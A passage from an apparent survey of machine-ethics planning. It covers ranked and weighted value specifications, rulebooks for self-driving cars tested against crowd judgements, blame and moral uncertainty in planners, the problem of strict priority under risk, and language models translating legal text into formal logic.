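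The result is less discouraging for robots whose plans are short. If *k* is at most about as large as the description of the problem, it is easy to verify that a proposed plan is better, because comparing two plans is easy. The search for a better plan is then in NP, and standard solvers often handle such problems well.

A program can also find a non-dominated plan in the qualitative ordering by calling a planner once per value. It goes through the values from the highest level to the lowest and keeps each value if some plan satisfies it together with those already kept. With μ = 3, the blood-delivery robot keeps G¬dangerous, G¬annoyed and F destination, then drops the goal of arriving without delay. Each call may still be slow, and if the planner stops early, the program could drop an achievable value. This method doesn't work for the quantitative ordering. With the values A, B and C above,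 a program that starts with A would keep only A and miss the plan that satisfies B and C.

### Weights that reproduce a ranking

The previous planners added up weighted violations, and the quantitative ordering turns out to be a special case of that. Let level *k* contain nₖ values, each with weight wₖ. Give every value in the lowest level a weight of 1, and make each higher weight one more than the total of everything below it:

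wₖ = 1 + Σ nⱼwⱼ, where the sum covers all levels *j* below *k*.

Suppose a robot has one value at the top level, ten at the second and ten at the third. Each third-level value gets a weight of 1, each second-level value gets 1 + 10 × 1 = 11, and the top-level value gets 1 + 10 × 11 + 10 × 1 = 121.

The weighted sum gives the same order. If two plans first differ at level k in the number of values they satisfy, the plan that satisfies more gains at least wₖ there and loses at most Σ nⱼwⱼ = wₖ − 1 at the lower levels, so its total is higher. If the plans satisfy the same number of values at every level, their totals are equal.

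So a designer who wants strict priorities can still use a weighted planner, such as a MaxSAT solver. No weighted sum can reproduce the inclusion-based ordering, because that ordering leaves some plans incomparable, while any two totals can be compared. But the plan with the highest total is still non-dominated in that ordering. A plan that dominated it would satisfy all the same values and at least one more at the first level where the two plans differ, and so would have a higher total.

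The equivalence requires that a plan can violate each value only once. Each of the vacuum robot's weights (1, 5, 200 and 40,000) is larger than the sum of the smaller ones, so they would preserve the ranking if each norm could be violated only once. Its minor norms can outweigh a major one only because the robot incurs a penalty at every step where it violates a norm.

The weights also grow quickly. With ten levels of ten values each, a top-level value needs a weight of 11⁹, or about 2.4 billion, and with twenty levels the top weight no longer fits in a 64-bit integer. Adding a value can also make the existing weights wrong. If the designer adds an eleventh value to the third level and forgets to update the other weights, violating all eleven carries the same total weight as violating one second-level value. The correct weights for the three levels are now 132, 12 and 1. With a value base,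 the designer would only need to add the formula to the list.

### What a strict ranking gives up

A formula is either true or false of a history, so a brief beep at one visitor and a blast that wakes a whole ward violate G¬annoyed equally. A designer can approximate degrees of annoyance with several formulas, such as "the noise never exceeds 60 decibels" and "the noise never exceeds 80 decibels", and put the second on a higher level, but every threshold needs its own place in the ranking.

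The other drawback is that no number of lower-level values can outweigh a value on a higher level. If somebody puts "never scratch a wall" on the first level next to "never do anything dangerous", the robot will wake every patient on the ward to avoid a scratch. Most people want this strictness for serious injuries, but few values deserve it, so the top levels should contain only a few.

Bienvenu, Fritz and McIlraith (2006) had already designed a planning language that avoids some of these problems. It expresses preferences over the whole course of a plan, including both its actions and its states. For each preference, the user lists alternatives from best to worst and labels each with a grade from a common scale, such as "excellent" or "poor". Bienvenu and colleagues describe these preferences as qualitative rather than ordinal. If a user says only that they prefer a quiet delivery to a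 loud one, and a fast one to a slow one, a planner can't compare a quiet, slow delivery with a loud, fast one. It can compare them if the user also grades loud as "poor" and slow as "acceptable". But the user then has to grade annoyance and delay on the same scale, which is part of what makes weights hard to choose.

*Specifying and computing preferred plans* (2011) describes PPlan, a planner for this language. After each action, PPlan rewrites every preference formula into what the rest of the plan must still satisfy, and the paper proves that this rewriting preserves the formula's meaning. PPlan extends the most promising partial plan first, up to a maximum length. The preferences in this work are a user's, but the method would work the same way for moral preferences.

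### Rulebooks for self-driving cars

Carmakers need to specify both how badly a rule is broken and which rules take priority. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a format for this that the company nuTonomy used for its self-driving cars. A *rule* is a function that assigns a number to every possible course of events, with 0 for full compliance and higher numbers for worse violations. For example, in *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021), a car that strays into the left lane by 1 metre at its furthest point scores 1 metre for lane-keeping. Censi and colleagues pay particular attention to what the car should do when it has to break a rule. Their rule against hitting people therefore measures the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid a collision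 will at least brake.

A **rulebook** is a set of such rules with a priority order that may leave some pairs open. One course of events is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more, there is a higher-priority rule that it violates less. Censi and colleagues illustrate this with a car that has an obstacle in front of it:

| Trajectory | Blocked by the obstacle | Crosses the lane boundary | Passes too close | Length |
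|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | yes | no | yes | shortest |
| b | no | no | yes | second |
| c | no | yes | no | third |
| d | no | yes | no | longest |

Not getting stuck has the highest priority and taking a short path has the lowest. The rulebook doesn't rank the two rules in between, lane-keeping and clearance, against each other. Trajectory a is therefore worse than all the others, and c is better than d because it is shorter, while b is incomparable with both c and d. If a regulator later ranks lane-keeping above clearance, the order from best to worst becomes b, c, d, a. With the opposite ranking, it becomes c, d, b, a.

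Rulebooks deliberately leave some rules unranked, so a national authority could fix the priorities that matter to it and leave the rest to regions and manufacturers. Censi and colleagues prove that three kinds of change never reverse an existing strict preference: ranking two rules that were unranked, merging rules of equal rank into one (for example, by a weighted sum), and adding a new rule below all the others. Adding a rule anywhere else may overturn earlier decisions.

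If a rulebook ranks all its rules in a single sequence from most to least important, it produces the lexicographic order used in *minimum-violation planning*. When the car can't follow every rule, the planner looks for the trajectory that violates them least, starting with the most important. At the other extreme, *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) equates weighted planning with a rulebook in which all the rules are equally important.

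### Ranks and degrees together

When a strict ranking compares degrees of violation, even a tiny difference on a higher rule overrides all the lower rules. Two trajectories that both pass too close to a pedestrian will hardly ever do so by exactly the same amount, so a difference of a millimetre decides between them. Weights can't reproduce this order. If the pedestrian rule has a weight of 1,000 and a lower rule a weight of 1, a difference of 1 on the lower rule outweighs a difference of 0.0005 on the pedestrian rule. Increasing the pedestrian rule's weight shrinks the differences that can be outweighed in this way but doesn't eliminate them.

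Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, therefore rank trajectories only by which rules they satisfy and use degrees to break ties. They number the rules from 1 (most important) to N and maximise

R = Σ [a^(N−i+1) · step(ρᵢ) + ρᵢ/N],

where ρᵢ is the margin by which the car satisfies rule *i* (negative if it violates the rule), and step(ρᵢ) is 0 for a violation and 1 otherwise. They prove that R respects the ranking if *a* is greater than 2 and no margin exceeds *a*/2 in size. With five rules and their choice of *a* = 2.01, satisfying the rules earns about 32.8, 16.3, 8.1, 4.0 and 2.0 points. The top rule is worth more than the other four together, which come to 30.5.

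The second term averages the margins over all the rules, so priorities don't affect the tie-break. If two trajectories both end in a collision and satisfy the same other rules, the planner may choose the one with the harder impact because it keeps the car further from the shoulder, whereas a rulebook would choose the one with the milder impact.

Veer and colleagues use a single sum for speed. They note that planning with N ranked rules can require solving 2^N optimisation problems in the worst case, while their planner solves two. It first picks the best of 6⁵ = 7,776 rough trajectories, then improves it by following the gradient of a version of R in which smooth curves replace the step functions. The planner produces about seven to ten plans per second in simulation, but the gradient stage may stop at a local optimum.

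How often the ranking matters depends on the traffic. *Lexicographic Descent* (2024) compares a gradient method for ranked rules with the usual method of optimising one level at a time. The two tied in 117 of 150 driving scenarios with five rules. In most of those ties, both methods satisfied all the rules, so any order of the rules would have worked.

### Do rulebooks match human judgement?

In *The Reasonable Crowd*, Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) tested a rulebook against people's opinions about driving. They simulated 576 drives through 92 traffic scenarios. Sixty-five annotators, all with more than 20,000 miles of driving experience in North America, watched pairs of drives through the same scenario and picked the more reasonable one. They judged 1,682 pairs, each about 24 times on average. Helou and colleagues then used a statistical model to turn the judgements into a score for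 each drive. Experts had written the 14-rule rulebook without seeing the data.

The rulebook gave no ranking for 118 of the pairs, or 7 per cent, mostly because the two drives came too close to vehicles on different sides and the experts hadn't ranked the rules for those two sides against each other. On the remaining pairs, its rankings matched the crowd's 78.9 per cent of the time. The median annotator agreed with the crowd 84.1 per cent of the time, so perfect agreement isn't a realistic standard.

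The test also allows a direct comparison between ranks and weights. One of the competing models was logistic regression, which in this case is a weighted sum of the violations with weights learned from other scenarios in the dataset. To make the rulebook answer every question, Helou and colleagues added a small decision tree for the incomparable pairs:

| Model | Agreement with the crowd | Agreement where annotators were nearly unanimous |
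|---|---|---|
| Rulebook with decision tree | 78.4% | 86.8% |
| Weighted sum | 79.1% | 90.4% |
| Random forest (hard to interpret) | 82.3% | 93.3% |

The overall difference between ranks and weights is well within the variation between test runs, although the weights had the advantage of being trained on similar data. But the methods make different kinds of mistakes, which the average doesn't show. In one pair, the car hits either a pedestrian or another vehicle. The weighted sum and the random forest both scored hitting the pedestrian as better, whereas 29 of 34 annotators preferred hitting the vehicle. The rulebook can't make this mistake, because it ranks the rule against hitting pedestrians and cyclists highest.

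The rulebook's own characteristic mistake appears in another pair of drives, where one car strays slightly onto the wrong side of the road and the other passes far too close to a vehicle on its right. Staying on the correct side has higher priority, so the rulebook ranked the near miss as the better drive. All 14 annotators who saw this pair disagreed. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring violations of a higher rule that fall below a threshold learned from data. This would introduce a small trade-off into the ranking and require a threshold for each rule.

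The evidence comes from a simplified simulation where the weather was always sunny, there were no traffic lights or bicycles, and the other road users didn't react to the car. The videos didn't always show clearly whether a collision had occurred, which may explain some of the odder votes. The annotators judged what looks reasonable, which isn't necessarily what is right.

Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026), in *ScenicRules*, tried a larger rulebook on the same data. They count more than 10³⁵ possible priority orders for its 19 rules, so they sorted the rules into groups and ranked the groups. Without the rules on progress and comfort, which the data didn't cover, this ranking matched the crowd on 80.9 per cent of the pairs. When they let the group order vary by scenario, always keeping safety-critical rules first, agreement rose to about 86 per cent. They appear to have chosen each order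 using the same judgements they scored it on, so some of this gain may not carry over to new scenarios.

One scenario shows why a fixed order fails. Several pedestrians walk up close to the car. The standard rulebook makes the car swerve to keep its distance, but most annotators wanted it to hold its course because the pedestrians had caused the problem. Ranking predictability above clearance fixes this scenario, but Chang and colleagues suspect that the fault is in the clearance rule itself, which doesn't account for who came too close to whom.

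The wording of a rule can matter as much as its rank. When Chang and colleagues required only the centre of the car, instead of the whole car, to stay on the correct side of the road, the rulebook's preference changed in 69 pairs and agreement fell from 81.0 to 79.0 per cent. Measuring clearance by the sum of all violations instead of the worst one changed the preference in only 6 pairs. Chang and colleagues also score how badly a car drives by giving each rule a weight of 2ᵐ, where *m* is the number of lower-priority rules. This preserves the ranking but makes the gaps between weights larger than necessary. For three levels of 1, 10 and 10 rules, from highest to lowest priority, the weights are 1,048,576, 1,024 and 1, although 121, 11 and 1 would be enough.

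## Planning when outcomes, other agents or the right moral theory are uncertain

The blood-delivery robot can predict exactly what each plan will lead to, so it can compare plans by comparing histories. A robot that works among people can rarely do this, because the people act at the same time and its own actions can fail. Its designers may also disagree about which moral theory it should follow.

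### Sharing toys

Grandi, Lorini and Parker (2023), in *Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values*, extend planning with a value base to several agents who act at once. Their example is Rob, a childcare robot that shares four toys between two children, Adam and Beth. At each step, an agent can do nothing or try to move a toy from one agent to another. The move succeeds only if the first agent has the toy and nobody else tries to take it from them at the same moment. Otherwise the toy stays where it is. The agents share three levels of values:

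| Level | Value | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Subsistence | FG(Adam has at least one toy), FG(Beth has at least one toy) |
| 2 | Property | G¬(an agent moves a toy that somebody else holds) |
| 3 | Equality | FG(Adam and Beth have the same number of toys) |

In a finite history, FG*φ* means that *φ* holds in the last state, so subsistence and equality concern only the outcome, while property concerns what agents do along the way. A rule about the air-horn needed a proposition such as *annoyed*, but the formulas here can mention actions directly. The formula do(i, a) is true whenever agent *i* performs action *a*, so even a failed attempt to grab a toy violates property.

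If Rob starts with two toys, it can satisfy all the values by giving one to each child. With only one toy, the best it can do is give the toy to one child, which respects property and satisfies one of the two subsistence values. But if the designer swaps subsistence and equality in the ranking, Rob keeps the toy, because leaving both children with nothing counts as giving them equal shares.

The equality formula requires both children to have exactly *n* toys for some number *n*, and this result depends on allowing *n* = 0. Otherwise, no plan could satisfy equality with a single toy, and Rob would give the toy away under either ranking.

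### Best cases and worst cases

A *joint plan* lists the actions of all the agents, so it produces a single history. It suits a central planner that can tell everybody what to do. If Rob doesn't know what Adam and Beth will do, it can choose only its own *individual plan*, and many histories are then possible. Grandi and colleagues define two ways to compare such plans:

- In the **optimistic** comparison, one plan is better if its best possible history is better.
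- In the **pessimistic** comparison, one plan is better if its worst possible history is better.

Both count the satisfied values at each level.

Pessimism fails when Rob starts with all the toys. Whichever toy Rob offers, Adam can reach for it at the same moment, in which case the toy stays with Rob. Every plan therefore has the same worst case, in which neither child has a toy and somebody has tried to grab one. All Rob's plans tie, even those in which Rob itself tries to grab toys.

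Optimism at least rules out grabbing, which violates property even in the best case, but it relies heavily on other people's cooperation. Suppose Rob has two toys and hands both to Adam, one after the other. In the best case, Adam passes the first toy to Beth while Rob is giving him the second, so this plan ties with giving each child a toy.

In another case, several agents want somebody to empty a bin. Optimistic reasoning gives Rob no basis for choosing between emptying it and doing nothing, because the bin ends up empty in the best case either way. Pessimistic reasoning favors emptying it, because if Rob does nothing, the worst case is that nobody else empties it either.

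Grandi and colleagues call a planning problem *resilient* if every individual plan could be part of an optimal joint plan, and *fragile* if every individual plan could be part of a worst one. They prove that an optimistic agent can't distinguish between any plans in a resilient problem, and that a pessimistic agent can't in a fragile one.

### Blame

Grandi and colleagues propose breaking these ties by asking what the agent might be to blame for:

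- An agent is **actively blameworthy** for violating a value if some joint plan satisfies that value, but no joint plan that includes the agent's own plan does.
- An agent is **passively blameworthy** if the others might act in such a way that its plan violates the value, while a different plan of its own would have satisfied it.

Similarly, an agent deserves active praise for a value that its plan guarantees, and passive praise for a value that holds even though the agent could have violated it.

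| Value | Rob's plan | Blame | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bin is empty | do nothing | passive | none |
| | empty the bin | none | active and passive |
| Property | grab a toy | active and passive | none |
| | grab nothing | none | passive |

Both cases can be resolved by asking whether Rob would be to blame. Rob should empty the bin and leave other people's toys alone. If Adam grabs a toy, Rob isn't to blame, because no plan it could have chosen would have stopped him.

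Grandi and colleagues don't rank plans by blame. A designer who wanted to do so would have to decide, for example, whether passive blame for a serious violation is worse than active blame for a minor one.

An agent can also incur passive blame very easily. Suppose Rob gives the first of two toys to Adam and then offers the second to Beth. Adam might reach for the second toy too, leaving Beth with nothing. If Rob had given Beth the first toy, she would have had one. Rob is therefore passively blameworthy for Beth's lack of a toy, even though its plan was fair, because the definition treats Rob as if it could have known what Adam would do.

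Uncertainty about other agents also makes plans computationally harder to compare. Comparing two joint plans takes polynomial time, but comparing two individual plans, optimistically or pessimistically, is PSPACE-complete because a program has to search through everything the others might do. Deciding whether a plan makes an agent actively or passively blameworthy is PSPACE-complete too, so any reasonable ordering based on blame would be at least as hard to compute.

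Some plans remain tied under all these criteria. Suppose two robots meet in a corridor and each has to pick a side. They collide if they pick the same side and pass safely otherwise. Whichever side the first robot picks, it may collide with the second, and it could have avoided that collision by picking the other side. Both plans therefore risk the same passive blame. To choose between them, the first robot needs to know how likely the second is to pick each side, but the model has no probabilities.

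### Looking back from each outcome

If probabilities are available, an agent can maximise expected value, as in expected act utilitarianism. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed an alternative called *hypothetical retrospection*, in which the agent imagines looking back on its decision from each possible outcome. Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, turned it into a program that works as follows:

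1. List the *branches* of each action, which are its possible outcomes with their probabilities.
2. For each branch, put forward the argument that the action was acceptable even though it led there.
3. Test this argument against every branch of every other action by asking two questions. Did this branch violate a moral principle that the other branch did not? And was this action more likely to violate that principle than the other action? If both answers are yes, the argument fails.
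4. Choose an action whose arguments all survive. If there isn't one, choose the action whose failed arguments have the lowest total probability.

For a theory that uses utilities, the two questions become whether the other branch turned out better and whether the other action had higher expected utility.

In Hansson's example, an agent can take an apple or toss a coin. Heads wins a holiday in Hawaii, and tails wins nothing. An agent that took the apple has to admit that it gave up a good chance of something far better. An agent that tossed the coin and lost would have been better off with the apple, but it can reply that the toss was the better bet and that it lost through bad luck, not a bad decision. The agent should therefore toss the coin.

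Hansson also wanted agents to look back from points along each branch, but the program looks back only from the end. The program could therefore miss someone the agent made unhappy and later compensated.

Kolker and colleagues tested the program on an automated university library. A student asks it for help the night before a test, and it detects that all the other students have borrowed the same book. Recommending the book would help the student but misuse the data of the other students, who have a 5 per cent chance of finding out. The student's probability of passing is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54 if the library recommends the book and 0.3 if it doesn't.

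| What matters | Library's choice |
|---|---|
| Passing is worth 1 | recommend |
| Passing is worth 1, and others finding out is worth −1 | recommend |
| Passing is worth 1, and others finding out is worth −5 | don't recommend |
| Others finding out is strictly worse than failing | don't recommend |
| Passing is worth 1, and a separate rule forbids misusing data | don't recommend |

In the third case, recommending the book has an expected value of 0.54 − 5 × 0.05 = 0.29, just below 0.3. In the last case, every branch of recommending the book breaks the rule, so all the arguments for recommending it fail. The argument for keeping quiet fails only if the student fails the test, which has a probability of 0.7. Neither action is fully acceptable, but keeping quiet comes closer.

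### Several moral theories in one planner

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2025) extends the procedure from single actions to policies in an MDP. Each moral theory can have its own kind of information and its own rule for combining it with probabilities. Under a utilitarian theory, each transition has a number, and a policy is evaluated by its expected total. Under an absolute ban on stealing, the only information is whether a theft occurs, and a policy violates the ban if there is any chance of a theft. The designer can rank the theories or leave them tied, for example because the people who must approve the system disagree.

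Their example is an old dilemma about a diabetic called Hal, who has lost his insulin through no fault of his own. A new supply will arrive in two hours. If he waits, he dies with a probability of 0.6 in each hour, so his chance of surviving is 0.4² = 0.16. His neighbour Carla has insulin, but Hal has no permission to take it, and she may need it herself. The two theories are utilitarianism, with −10 for each death, and a ban on stealing, and neither ranks above the other:

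| Policy | Outcome | Probability | Which theory objects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Hal survives | 0.16 | neither |
| | Hal dies in the first hour | 0.60 | utilitarianism |
| | Hal dies in the second hour | 0.24 | utilitarianism |
| Steal | both survive | 0.60 | the ban |
| | only Hal dies | 0.15 | the ban |
| | only Carla dies | 0.15 | the ban |
| | both die | 0.10 | the ban |

Stealing has an expected utility of −5 and waiting has −8.4, so there can be a utilitarian objection only to waiting, and only if Hal dies. Under the ban, there is an objection to every outcome of stealing. A policy's *non-acceptability* is the total probability of its outcomes that are open to objection under at least one theory, which is 0.84 for waiting and 1.0 for stealing. Hal should therefore wait, although stealing would raise his own chance of survival from 16 to 75 per cent.

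This score ignores how much is at stake. Suppose waiting meant certain death for Hal and stealing harmed nobody. Both policies would then score 1.0, so the planner would have no reason to prefer stealing unless the designer ranked utilitarianism above the ban.

The printed formula for non-acceptability differs from this worked example because it counts every attacking history separately. Three waiting histories attack each outcome of stealing, which gives stealing a score of 3.0. The verdict is the same here, but under the printed formula it depends on irrelevant details. If the designer split "both survive" into four histories that differed only in the weather, the score for waiting would rise from 0.84 to 3.36, and Hal should steal. The program avoids this particular problem by merging histories that the theories evaluate identically.

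To find the policies worth comparing, the planner uses a version of AO*, a search algorithm that explores only promising parts of an MDP:

1. Begin at the starting state, with a rough estimate of how well each theory's requirements can be met.
2. Expand the states that promising policies can reach. For each state and time, compute a set of vectors, with one entry per theory.
3. Discard a vector if another is at least as good for every theory and better for at least one.
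4. Repeat until the search has expanded every promising state and the estimates have stopped changing.
5. Extract the remaining policies, list their possible histories and compare them by hypothetical retrospection.

The ranking of the theories matters only in the last step. The planner can also include ordinary costs and discard policies that exceed a budget. Without this limit, an ethical investment program might donate to charity until its owner was bankrupt.

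### A longer version of the insulin case

In the main experiment, the delivery is 200 minutes away and each step lasts ten minutes. Hal has a 0.6 chance of dying at each step without insulin, and a 0.2 chance of being arrested if he sets out for Carla's house. He can leave money for the insulin. Carla has a 0.1 chance of dying at each step without it. Hal's well-being and Carla's are now separate theories:

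| Theories | Hal's policy | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Hal and Carla equal | steal | 0.109 |
| Hal above Carla | steal | 0 |
| Carla above Hal | wait | 0 |
| Hal, Carla and a ban on stealing, all equal | steal | 0.237 |
| Hal and a ban on stealing without compensation, both above Carla | steal and leave a large sum | 0.147 |

Under Kolker and colleagues' own rules, the objections behind the 0.109 in the first row must come from Carla's theory. The planner chooses the same policy when Hal's theory comes first, so no other policy is better for Hal, and his theory gives no grounds for objecting. If a death still counts as −10, Carla's expected loss of 1.10 corresponds to an 11 per cent risk of death, which is close to 0.109. Kolker and colleagues instead suggest that the figure probably reflects outcomes in which Hal steals the insulin and dies anyway.

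With an equally ranked ban on stealing, Hal should now steal, whereas in the two-hour version he should wait. This is probably because he often dies or gets arrested before he can take anything, so fewer outcomes violate the ban. Adding the ban raises non-acceptability by 0.128, which is exactly 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.4, the chance of avoiding arrest and surviving two steps. The ban therefore counts for less when the theft is less likely to succeed, which is odd for a ban that is supposed to be absolute.

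The problem has 286 combinations of state and time. In the tests without costs, the search expanded 243 of them, so the estimates saved little work. Average run times ranged from 43.6 to 59.2 milliseconds on a 2020 laptop and generally rose with the number of theories. Another version of the paper reports 52.1 to 77.0 milliseconds. Results from such a small problem are a poor guide to performance on larger ones. A policy can have exponentially many histories, and the program compares the histories of every policy with those of the others. Kolker and colleagues therefore expect time and memory to grow exponentially, and they recommend the planner for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny.

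### Strict rankings under risk

When Carla's theory comes first, Hal has to stay at home, and his chance of surviving until the delivery is 0.4²⁰, or about one in 90 million. He would have to stay at home even if stealing the insulin put Carla at a risk of only one in a million, because a strict ranking depends only on which risk is lower, not on the size of the difference.

Suppose a hospital robot delivers meals by one of two routes, and its first priority is not to injure anyone:

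| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of injuring somebody | 0.000003 | 0.000002 |
| Probability that the meal arrives hot | 1 | 0 |
| Probability of annoying somebody | 0 | 1 |

The robot takes route B every time. Over a million deliveries, this prevents one injury on average, but every meal arrives cold and every trip annoys someone. A planner with the vacuum robot's weights of 40,000 for an injury and 5 for an interruption would choose route A, because the additional risk adds an expected penalty of only 40,000 × 0.000001 = 0.04.

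Like degrees of violation, probabilities hardly ever tie exactly, so the planner almost never reaches the second level. They are also hard to estimate precisely. The designer would need about 20 million simulated runs of each route to separate the two injury risks by two standard errors. With fewer runs, random error could easily determine which route looks safer, and the robot would choose that route regardless of everything else.

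Philosophers have studied the same problem for absolute moral rules. *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* starts from the view that one should always save a life rather than spare any number of people a mild headache. What this view requires is less clear if the attempt to save the life might fail. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that anyone who gives one consideration strict priority over another has three options, and that all of them have serious problems:

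- **Zero tolerance.** Any risk of violating the higher rule outweighs every lower good. Almost every action carries some such risk, so the lower goods hardly ever count.
- **Maximal tolerance.** The priority applies only when a violation is certain. Almost nothing is certain, so the higher rule hardly ever counts.
- **A threshold.** The priority applies only when the risk exceeds some level *t*. Below *t*, a large enough benefit can justify the risk.

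### Thresholds

A threshold, the most natural choice for an engineer, gives inconsistent answers when risks accumulate. Suppose *t* is one in a thousand and each delivery carries a 0.0009 risk of injury. Each delivery is acceptable, but over a thousand deliveries the probability of at least one injury is 1 − 0.9991¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 59 per cent, so the series is forbidden.

The designer could apply the threshold to the whole series instead. The robot would then have to stop after its first delivery, because a second would raise its total risk to about 0.0018, but an identical new robot could still make that delivery. Huemer points out that if the threshold covers everything an agent has done, jurors who have already convicted a possibly innocent defendant need stronger evidence to convict in their next trial than other jurors do.

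Another reply limits the risk to each individual, whatever the total risk. This would allow the thousand deliveries if they affected different people. Huemer objects with a case in which the limit is 10 per cent and a soldier can end a just war in one of two ways. He can shoot one man who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being an innocent non-combatant, or have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. Each inhabitant of the ten cities faces a 10 per cent risk, so the rule permits destroying the city and forbids shooting the man.

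Thresholds also create a sharp boundary. In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) explains that this boundary is hard to express as a value function because, if some benefit outweighs a small risk, a larger benefit should apparently outweigh a larger risk. A planner can still enforce the boundary by discarding plans above the threshold before it compares the rest, as Makarova and Abbas's algorithm is meant to do by requiring a minimum probability of success. With a threshold of 0.001, however, a modest benefit may justify a risk of 0.00099, but no benefit can justify a risk of 0.00101.

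A designer might instead ignore small *differences* in risk. Suppose differences of up to 0.0001 count as ties, and three plans compare as follows:

| Plan | Risk of injury | Lower-level values satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0.00009 | 2 |
| C | 0.00018 | 3 |

B beats A and C beats B, because in both pairs the risks count as tied and the lower-level values decide. But A beats C, because A's risk is lower by more than 0.0001. Every plan loses to another, so the planner has no best plan. It can avoid the cycle by considering only plans within 0.0001 of the lowest available risk. That leaves A and B, and B wins. But if A becomes unavailable, B has the lowest risk, so C also qualifies and wins. The choice between B and C therefore depends on whether A is available, even though the planner wouldn't choose A anyway.

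### Does retrospection solve the problem?

Hypothetical retrospection with ranked theories has the same problem as any other strict ranking. Even a slight preference for a policy under a higher-ranked theory overrides every objection to that policy under lower-ranked theories. The 2023 paper acknowledges this problem for its ranked utilities, which take priority "no matter how remote their probabilities". Its example is an agent that gives up a lifetime's supply of apples for a tiny chance of the holiday.

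If the theories have equal rank, retrospection handles the meal robot well when an injury is very unlikely, but not when the risk is substantial. Suppose one theory forbids injuries and another forbids serving cold meals. Route A has a 0.000003 probability of violating the first, and route B is certain to violate the second, so the robot takes route A. If route A instead had a 30 per cent chance of injuring somebody and route B had none, the robot would still take route A to keep the food hot, because 0.3 is less than 1. To prevent this, the designer has to go back to ranking the theories or specify how much worse an injury is than a cold meal.

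Huemer recommends giving up strict priority and instead assigning a violation a finite weight, multiplied by its probability. The vacuum robot's planner does this with the chance that somebody steps on the glass. With finite weights, enough cold meals will outweigh an injury, however large the injury's weight.

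## Making a running agent comply and measuring whether it does

Suppose a factory has a written rule that robots must keep goods out of a certain area. It takes three translations for the rule to affect a robot arm. First, somebody turns the text into a formula. Second, while the arm is working, software turns camera images into the facts that the formula mentions, such as "the cube is in the centre cell". A reasoner then concludes that the centre cell is forbidden. Third, the motion planner has to turn that conclusion into a limit on particular movements.

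In *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) measured errors in the last two translations. They call the mismatch between the world and the facts the *grounding isomorphism gap*, and the mismatch between a verdict and the motion constraint the *ontological isomorphism gap*. In the field of AI and law, "isomorphism" means a close match between a legal text and its encoding.

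### From text to formula

Encoding laws by hand is slow. Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, cite largely anecdotal evidence that an experienced person manages four or five pages a day. They tested whether language models could do the work on an Australian code of consumer protection for telephone customers. The models received instructions and three worked examples, then wrote rules in defeasible deontic logic. Horner and colleagues compared the output with 52 rules that experts had written for the same 22 passages:

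| Task | Best precision | Best recall |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the propositions | 86.2% | 84.1% |
| Write a rule with the right conclusion | 93.3% | 84.6% |
| Get the whole rule right | 80.6% | 69.2% |

Precision is the share of the model's output that matches the experts' version, and recall is the share of the experts' version that the model found. The best figures come from different models and set-ups.

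The models always labelled obligations, permissions and prohibitions correctly in these tests. This task may not need a language model, because words such as "must" and "may" largely indicate a rule's type. In *PolicyKG* (2026), a simple classifier based on word counts correctly identified the type of 90.3 per cent of 443 institutional rules, compared with 86.9 per cent for a small language model.

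The conditions of a rule are harder to translate. Some models joined two conditions with "and" where the law has "or". One translation listed four situations in which a company may close a complaint but left out the general ban to which they are exceptions. The models also mishandled cross-references. They created a proposition for "clause 8.2.1(c) has been complied with" but didn't use it when they translated clause 8.2.1(c), so no rule could make it true.

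But a mismatch with the experts isn't always a mistake, since some of the models' extra rules had a basis in the text that the experts had ignored. Horner and colleagues also describe an experiment in which three experienced coders independently encoded the same provisions of the Australian Copyright Act. Only about 3 per cent of their rules agreed in meaning. When the coders settled on a common vocabulary first, agreement rose to between 26 and 53 per cent.

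Temporal logic allows a stricter test, because a program can check whether two formulas are true of exactly the same histories. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) and *LTLGuard* (2026) both describe systems that force a model's output to follow the grammar of LTL:

| System | Well-formed formulas | Correct meaning |
|---|---|---|
| *NeuroNL2LTL* | 93.7% | 27.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with five examples, on the same test | 79.8% | 15.4% |
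| Mistral-7B alone | 10.0% | 7.1% |
| Mistral-7B with *LTLGuard* | 92.8% | 38.5% |

The two tests use different sentences, so the figures in the first two rows aren't comparable with those in the last two. In both tests, the grammar repairs far more formulas than it makes correct. *NeuroNL2LTL* also checks that each formula can be true and isn't trivial, and 86.2 per cent of its outputs pass every check. Since only 27.8 per cent have the right meaning, at least 58.4 per cent pass every check but have the wrong meaning. Drechsler and Plump suggest that a language model could propose formal properties from policy documents, a program could check their syntax and consistency, and experts could approve the result. On these figures, the experts would have to catch most of the errors.

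The models in that table are small or date from 2024, and newer ones do better on ordinary requirements. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) reports near-perfect results on most of its benchmark, especially where a sentence has a clear trigger and response. The remaining failures persisted over repeated attempts. One simple-looking requirement about receiving a message, checking it and correcting errors was repeatedly translated into formulas that resembled the right one but had a different meaning.

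Nested exceptions cause similar trouble in legal texts. *From Statute to Control Flow* (2026) tested models from late 2025, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and found that with standard prompting they often reach a plausible decision but miss an exception inside another exception. *DeonticBench* (2026) contains 6,232 tasks that require applying real rules, in some cases by translating them into the programming language Prolog. All the models tested on it struggled with the hardest tasks, and letting them reason for longer didn't consistently help.

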